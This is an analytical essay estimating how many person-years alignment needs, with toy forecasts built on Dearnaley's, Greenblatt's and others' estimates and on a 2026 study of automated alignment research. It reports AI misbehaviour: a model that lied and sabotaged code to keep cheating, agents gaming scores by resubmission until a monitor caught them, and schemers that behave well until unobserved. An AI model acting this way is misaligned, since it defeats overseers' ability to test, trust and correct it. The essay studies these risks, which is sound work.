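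According to Dearnaley, people who think alignment is close to P versus NP in difficulty usually believe that most current work will not help with superintelligent AI, and that a solution depends on an abstract advance that hardly anyone is pursuing. He doubts both claims, arguing that safety in most fields, with exceptions such as cryptography, comes from adding precautions and fixing weaknesses until the result is good enough. If he is wrong, most of the 3,600–27,000 person-years were not effective effort, and the failure to solve alignment so far is weak evidence about how much of the right kind of work it needs.

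The numbers have several problems. Language models made nearly all the estimates, and they disagreed. For the work done on alignment, one of Claude's ranges was 5,300–8,700 and one of ChatGPT's was 12,000–26,000. Dearnaley dealt with this by combining the lowest and highest figures and adding some related theory. He points out that the wide range matters less than it seems, since rocketry went from one end of it to the other in nine years. It matters more for steam engines, where the same range runs from less than a quarter finished to completely finished.

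The steam-engine estimate's figures for boiler inspectors are also inconsistent. It gives a total of 10,000–20,000 person-years, based on 500–1,500 inspectors over 45 years, but multiplying those numbers gives 22,500–67,500. The smaller total could be right only if there were far fewer inspectors for much of that time.

It's also questionable whether inspectors belong in the count, since they mostly applied rules that other people had worked out. Without them, steam-engine safety took 2,600–9,500 person-years, and alignment may already have passed that. This would strengthen Dearnaley's conclusion that alignment is the harder problem. But Apollo presumably needs a similar correction, because more than 95% of its person-years come from the NASA programme, and many of those people must have built and operated equipment. Most of the people counted for alignment do research, so the comparison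 probably makes Apollo look too hard.

The choice of comparisons matters even more. When readers discussed McAleese's figures, he gave examples ranging from Newton, who worked out gravitation alone, to the 400,000 people who worked on Apollo. He also listed the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers over 13 years. Even if all of them had worked full-time throughout, the total would be only 39,000 person-years, about a ninetieth of Dearnaley's figure for rocketry. These examples are mostly successes, so they largely leave out problems that took similar effort and stayed unsolved.

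Finally, Dearnaley estimated progress without measuring it. He thinks alignment is ahead of where rocketry was in 1954, partly because stock market investors are betting heavily that companies can build human-level AI and control it. Their bets are better evidence of how much money people will spend than of how much alignment researchers have achieved.

His main conclusion depends on very little of this detail. An observer who knows only that 10,000 person-years have failed to solve the problem, and who has a log-uniform prior reaching up to 10 million, should give a 69% chance that the difficulty is between 30,000 and 3.5 million person-years, which is harder than steam-engine safety and easier than Apollo. That range covers about two of the three remaining factors of ten, so most people who are very unsure would favour it. His claim that the field is 10–20% done is more useful, but it is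 based on a gut feeling.

### How much of the progress came from effort?

Dearnaley has at least halved his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. He divides his reasons into properties of language models, worries that did not hold up, luck and hard-won progress.

The first group is large. Before language models, researchers worried about how anyone could write down human values precisely enough to train an AI on them. They also worried that an AI might think in concepts people could not understand. Language models learn a great deal about human values and concepts from the text they train on. This happened because AI companies trained models on text to make them capable, not because of work by safety researchers.

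He considers it lucky that many models reason in text people can read and monitor, and that researchers could easily train models to confess when they had done something wrong. His examples of hard-won progress include methods for studying what happens inside a model. In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in general. By June, several teams had explained the effect and found how to reverse it.

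The arrival of language models is mostly a matter of timing, in the sense used earlier. It changed how much alignment work a person-year could achieve, and may also have made the whole problem smaller. This affects what the 10–20% figure implies about the remaining work.

Suppose the field has done 10,000 person-years of work and is 15% finished. If all the progress came from effort, each percentage point took about 670 person-years, and the remaining 85 points would take about 57,000 at that rate. But if ten of the 15 points came from language models, effort produced only five, at 2,000 person-years each. The remaining 85 would then take 170,000 person-years, three times as many.

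This estimate may be too pessimistic, because much of the early work was on kinds of AI that nobody built. If only the work since 2022, which is 60% of the total, contributed to the five points, the remaining 85 would take about 100,000 person-years. The remaining effort also depends on whether the help from language models lasts. Dearnaley assumes that superintelligent AI will be based on a language model or be able to use one. If companies switch to a design that reasons without readable text, some of the progress could be lost.

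Good luck may also have been less unusual than it looks. Dearnaley uses a 2022 list of dangers by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the field, as a record of what researchers feared. People who write such lists try to include everything that could go wrong, so some of the dangers should turn out not to apply. Dearnaley suspects that he used to read such lists as forecasts. If so, part of his change of mind only corrected that error and is not evidence that alignment had become easier.

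### What if nobody would recognise a solution?

Most of the earlier calculations assume that if somebody had solved the problem, people would know. People can see whether a boiler explodes or astronauts reach the Moon, and mathematicians can check a proof. Nobody can check in the same way whether an alignment method will work on systems much more capable than people, because those systems do not exist yet. Even when they do, a misaligned one might behave well until it no longer had to.

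Hubinger calls the resulting task "one-shotting alignment". Developers would have to trust a training process to produce an aligned system without fully understanding the system's behaviour or being able to test reliably whether they had succeeded. The second International AI Safety Report, the work of more than 100 experts, describes a milder version of this difficulty. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the report warns that test results cannot reliably predict real-world risk, and that current safeguards may or may not work well enough on more capable systems.

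This makes failure weaker evidence that a problem is hard. In the original example, failure raised the probability of "hard" from 50% to 80%, or to 60% if half of all correct solutions went unnoticed. If people would recognise only 10% of correct solutions, an easy problem has a 92% chance of seeming unsolved and a hard one 98%, so failure raises the probability only to 52%. If they would never recognise a solution, the probability stays at 50% whether researchers have spent ten person-years or ten million, and someone may already have proposed a method that would work.

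Apparent success is also unreliable evidence when alignment methods are tested on weaker systems. Suppose researchers develop 100 methods, 20 of which would work on superintelligent AI. In tests on weaker systems, 95% of the methods that would work pass, but so do 80% of those that would not. Of the 83 methods that pass, 64 would fail on superintelligent AI. More effort would produce more methods that pass, without making it much clearer which ones to trust.

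Asking the system itself does not solve this, because aligned and misaligned systems might both give reassuring answers. Dearnaley expects a sufficiently aligned superintelligence to help people find and correct its remaining faults, but a misaligned one would try to mislead them. But he points out that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, and researchers are testing methods that use this, such as having AI systems debate each other. Hubinger hopes that looking inside a model will reveal misalignment that does not show in its behaviour. To the extent that these methods work, people would recognise more solutions, and failure would again be evidence of difficulty.

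Some alignment failures can already be observed. Christiano said he would learn a lot from seeing an AI behave well in order to betray people later, especially if its developers had made a modest effort to prevent it. If an alignment method fails on a weak system, that is also good evidence against the method, even though passing would not have shown that it works on a stronger one. A list of the methods that have failed, and why, is therefore more informative than the fact that alignment is still unsolved.

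Researchers can also create problems with known answers. They train a misaligned model, called a model organism, and ask another team to find out what is wrong with it. If teams with good tools kept failing for years, that would be evidence that detecting misalignment is hard, because a correct answer would have been recognized.

Success would be encouraging only if the model resembled one that might arise by accident. Dearnaley describes a fairly realistic case from November 2025, in which Anthropic deliberately used its own training environments carelessly. The resulting model generally acted as if it were aligned, but it was willing to lie and sabotage code to keep cheating at its tasks. It still failed Anthropic's standard alignment tests. A model that passed those tests, but that a few people knew was misaligned, would be a much better measure of the field's progress.

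## How does effort enter a forecast that alignment will be solved in time?

A solution to alignment has to arrive before AI systems become dangerous without one. To forecast whether it will, one needs a probability distribution over the problem's difficulty, a projection of future research effort and a deadline set by AI progress.

In this invented example, researchers have already spent 10,000 person-years on alignment, a round figure that could easily be wrong by a factor of three. They now add about 1,900 person-years a year, and that rate grows by 21% a year. (McAleese's count of technical researchers doubled from 2022 to 2025, which is about 26% a year.) The difficulty is distributed log-uniformly up to 3.5 million person-years, Dearnaley's estimate for rocketry through Apollo. The deadline is five years away.

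By the deadline, total effort will have reached about 25,900 person-years. Since the first 10,000 failed, the chance that the difficulty lies below 25,900 is

ln(25,900/10,000)/ln(3,500,000/10,000) = 0.16

The forecast is therefore 16%, assuming alignment has a solution that people would recognise. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance alignment is impossible should lower this to 13%.

Total effort grows by the same proportion every year, so each year adds about three percentage points to the probability that alignment is solved in time. An uncertain deadline can therefore be replaced by its average. If the deadline is equally likely to be two or eight years away, the probability is 16%, the same as if it were certain to be five years away.

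### Which part of the forecast changed?

| Assumptions | Total effort by the deadline (person-years) | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 25,900 | 16% |
| Yearly effort stops growing | 19,500 | 11% |
| Yearly effort grows by 42% instead of 21% | 35,900 | 22% |
| Deadline two years later | 38,000 | 23% |
| Highest possible difficulty ten times lower | 25,900 | 27% |
| Faster growth, later deadline and lower ceiling together | 67,800 | 54% |

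Doubling the growth rate raises the forecast about as much as adding two years. Lowering the ceiling on difficulty to 350,000 person-years raises it more than either, without any extra work, because it rules out difficulties that together had a 39% chance of including the true one.

Two forecasters might both put the chance that alignment will be solved in time at about 22%, one because she expects funding to rise and the other because he expects AI progress to slow. If a large funder then withdrew, she would have to lower her forecast, but he might not. Each should report all three parts of the forecast so that other people can tell which news would change it.

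A forecaster who changes several parts at once should also show the effect of each one alone. Adding up the three separate gains in the table gives 39%, but the combined forecast is 54%. The combined forecast is higher because each doubling of effort adds 19 percentage points with the lower ceiling, compared with 12 with the higher one.

We can sort published changes of mind in the same way. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new figure assumes no further progress on alignment, so an expectation of more effort can't explain the drop. He had found current models more aligned than he anticipated, which lowered his estimate of the problem's difficulty.

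Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for overseeing more capable systems had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. The first observation should raise a forecast and the second should lower it, so reporting only the net change would hide both.

The forecast also depends on how much of the effort is relevant to the real problem. Suppose only a tenth of both past and future work is relevant. Effective effort still grows 2.6-fold in five years, but it starts from only 1,000 person-years, further from what a solution might require, so the forecast falls from 16% to 12%. If only a tenth of past work was relevant but all future work will be, the forecast rises to 35%, because little relevant work has been done so far and the next five years would multiply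 it by 17.

### When the same news changes two parts

News about AI often changes both the expected effort on alignment and its estimated difficulty. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment that severe. It then added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope. The new tests are extra effort, but the audits' failure suggests misalignment is harder to detect than the company had thought.

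To see the combined effect, suppose a forecaster thinks the ceiling on difficulty is equally likely to be 350,000 or 3.5 million person-years. She is about to learn whether a serious incident has occurred. The probability that one has is 20% if the lower ceiling is correct and 60% if the higher one is. If an incident has occurred, alarm will double the growth rate of yearly effort from 21% to 42%.

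Suppose the incident has occurred. If she changes only the growth rate, her forecast is 29%. But the incident is also three times as likely with the higher ceiling as with the lower one, so the probability of the higher ceiling should rise from 50% to 75%. If she makes both changes, her forecast is 25%. If she changed only the difficulty and forgot that people would respond, it would be 19%.

The correct forecast before the news was already 24%, the weighted average of 25% if there was an incident (a 40% chance) and 23% if there was none (a 60% chance). So an incident that doubles the field's growth should hardly change her forecast, because she had already allowed for both the incident and the response.

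She could also count the incident twice over time. Suppose she doubles the growth rate when she hears of it, and the new researchers arrive six months later, as she predicted. If she then raises the growth rate again, or treats their arrival as fresh evidence that the problem is hard, she is counting the same news again. Writing down the reason for each change would help her notice this.

Good news can cause the same mistake in reverse, because people who think a problem is nearly solved may stop working on it. Transformer reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. If many others agreed and left, a forecaster who lowered their estimate of the difficulty but not of future effort would be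 too optimistic.

### Does more effort help?

*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* argues that there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field hardly grows. The illustrative case is partly consistent with this, since the chance of success is still 11% if yearly effort stays constant, compared with 16% if it grows.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected AI researchers to work much more on alignment if it became necessary. In a special issue of the Alignment Newsletter, he summarised AI Impacts' interviews with four relatively optimistic researchers, including himself and Christiano. Shah was optimistic mainly because he thought AI researchers would see problems in advance and solve them, since nobody wants to build unaligned AI. He put the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe at around 90%, even without additional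 work by people who prioritise the long-term future. Another interviewee, Adam Gleave, also expected AI researchers to solve safety problems eventually, and thought they hadn't started because it seemed premature.

On this view, the field's present size is a poor guide to future effort. In the illustrative case, if 20,000 AI researchers moved to alignment for the last two years before the deadline, they would add 40,000 person-years. This would raise the forecast from 16% to 32%, as long as they were as productive as the people already there.

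Robin Hanson, an economist and the fourth interviewee, thought late effort would be more productive than early effort. He wanted perhaps a hundred people to pay attention to the problem, with most resources saved until the problem became clearer or there was a concrete design to work on. If he is right, a person-year of work near the deadline should count for more than one now.

But the late response also has to produce real solutions. Shah thought a likely source of disagreement was whether AI researchers would solve the problems they saw or apply quick fixes that fail on more capable systems. If they applied quick fixes, most of the 40,000 person-years would not be effective effort. He also expected AI to improve gradually. If it improved in a sudden jump, people might get no useful warning. Shah put the chance of doom in that case at 70%, though he was far less sure of this figure than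 of his others.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubts that companies will make the effort unless regulation forces them to. Transformer reports that he thinks safe AI is possible but would require companies to make their systems millions of times safer, to match the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors. He and Shah disagree about how effort will change over time, so evidence about how companies respond to problems would help settle the disagreement.

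Christiano thought that AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could cut this loss by about half, to 5%. These figures measure lost expected value rather than the probability of catastrophe, so they aren't directly comparable with Shah's 90%.

Adding people may also not make up for a lack of time. A researcher can't test a theory before somebody has thought of it, and if each step depends on the result of the last, a larger field still has to wait for the same results.

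Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment requires a chain of steps that takes six years however many people work on it. With a five-year deadline, the original forecast falls from 16% to 10%. Doubling the growth rate raises it only to 13%, because extra people cannot help in the cases that need six years. Extending the deadline by two years raises it to 23%, the same as without the serial steps. Extra time therefore helps much more than faster growth here, whereas the two helped almost equally in the first table.

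Greenblatt thinks trying harder would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which he has called "very elastic to how much people try". In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (7 October 2025), he considers five levels of political will. His estimates of the risk range from 7%, if strong international cooperation allows ten years of extensive safety work, to 75%, if there is almost no dedicated effort. In odds, that is roughly a fortyfold difference.

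These estimates combine more effort with more time, so they can't show how much either would achieve alone. They are also far more optimistic about a serious attempt than the illustrative case, in which ten years of 42% growth gives a 50% chance of a solution. A forecaster who accepts Greenblatt's 7% must therefore expect something else to help. The problem might be easier than a ceiling of 3.5 million person-years suggests, AI systems might do much of the work, or people might avoid a takeover without a complete solution.

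The 7% is also conditional on the political will existing. Governments might agree to ten years of caution only after seeing alarming evidence, and that evidence could also mean that alignment is unusually hard. The gap between 7% and 75% may therefore differ from how much trying harder would help in any one world.

In one of the less ambitious plans, the leading AI company uses a lead of two to nine months over its competitors to work on misalignment. At the original rate of growth, nine more months of work by people would add only about two percentage points to the illustrative forecast. But the lead could make a large difference if AI systems did most of the research.

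### How much does work by AI systems count?

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested how well AI agents could do one kind of alignment research. The agents, built with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had to retrain small open models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests.

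Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score before trying again. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had not optimised for. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure.

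For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents an average of 6.4 hours.

However, the researchers could not see how their ideas performed and improve them, while the agents' best result was the highest of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

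Different ways of converting the agents' work into person-years give different answers. Five agents working for 6.4 hours is 32 agent-hours. The 28 researchers had at most 224 hours in total, or 32 per failure. By this rough count, an hour of an agent's work was equivalent to about an hour of a researcher's. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the hardware for training, compared with $150 for a researcher, so a dollar bought about 37 times as many agent-hours as researcher-hours.

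The agents' work looks much smaller if we count separate approaches. For the problem of models deferring to users' false beliefs, 98% of the agents' proposals trained the model on its own better answers. For power-seeking, 95% used methods that train a model to prefer one answer over another. In Wu's model, many variants of one approach like these count for little more than a single attempt.

The exchange rate between agent-years and person-years could matter more than any other part of the forecast. At $4 an hour, 100,000 agent-years would cost about $800 million, again excluding training hardware. Suppose AI companies bought that much work before the five-year deadline. The forecast would rise from 16% to 43% if each agent-year counted as a full person-year, but only to 17% if a hundred agent-years counted as one person-year.

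How many should count depends on whether people can check the work. In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith distinguishes research that improves a clear numerical score, ordinary science, and conceptual research, which people mostly judge by thinking about it. The August experiment is of the first kind. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating work that experiments or formal proofs can check, but he worries about conceptual research because people have a much weaker record of judging it.

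*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents could produce a convincing but false case that a system is safe, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents that share training data and internal parameters also tend to make the same mistakes, so their papers together may provide much less evidence than they seem to.

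Suppose a new system is equally likely to be scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) or not. Ten studies find no sign of scheming, and each had a 50% chance of missing it if it were present. If the studies are independent, the chance that the system is scheming falls to 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that they all share a false assumption that would make them miss it, the chance of scheming falls only to 9%. Another thousand studies that rely on the same assumption would barely lower it further.

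Carlsmith has a partial answer to this problem. Agents that are good at experiments could test ways of checking conceptual research, such as using one AI system to criticise another, so that people could trust more of that research. The work people can already check would then make the remaining work more productive. He also warns that researchers might build suitable agents and still not have enough time or computing power to use them.

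The August experiment included an early test of whether an AI system can help align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But this doesn't show that Sonnet 5 did nearly all of the alignment work, because the early version had already received some alignment training, Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose its solution, and the audit covered only the ten known failures.

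A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating among the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that future ones might.

Using more agents may cause problems too. In a separate study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

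Better AI agents can also bring the deadline closer, because companies use them to build more capable systems. Suppose agents add the equivalent of 10,000 person-years of alignment work. If the deadline stays five years away, the forecast rises from 16% to 22%. If the agents also shorten it to three years, the forecast rises only to 17%.

Chen and colleagues think alignment research may benefit less from automation than capability research does. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train and test. More serious failures may appear only after a system has worked for days, so each test would take much longer. This is again serial time, which adding agents would not shorten.

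### What would count as solving alignment?

Of the published forecasts in this section, Shah's concerned existential catastrophe, Greenblatt's AI takeover and Dalrymple's human extinction. The illustrative 16% is the chance of a recognised solution before the deadline. The remaining 84% is not the chance of catastrophe, because developers might hold back a dangerous system, or a system might turn out to be safe without anyone knowing how to guarantee it.

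A scorable forecast needs a date, a test and a judge. For alignment, that means forecasting something more limited than a full solution. One possible question is whether, by the end of 2028, independent teams will find the hidden flaw in at least eight of ten model organisms that pass the standard tests. An outside panel could choose the models and judge the answers.

Benchmark scores like those in the August experiment would be easier to use, but they cover only failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues also warn that benchmarks need replacing as models become more capable. A forecast that some method will close 90% of the gap on a named benchmark could come true mainly because the benchmark had become too easy.

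The forecaster should therefore also state how strong the result would be as evidence about alignment itself. Suppose she thinks the teams would pass the hidden-flaw test 90% of the time if alignment is on course to be solved before the deadline, and 50% of the time if it isn't. Success would raise her forecast from 16% to 26%, and failure would lower it to 4%.
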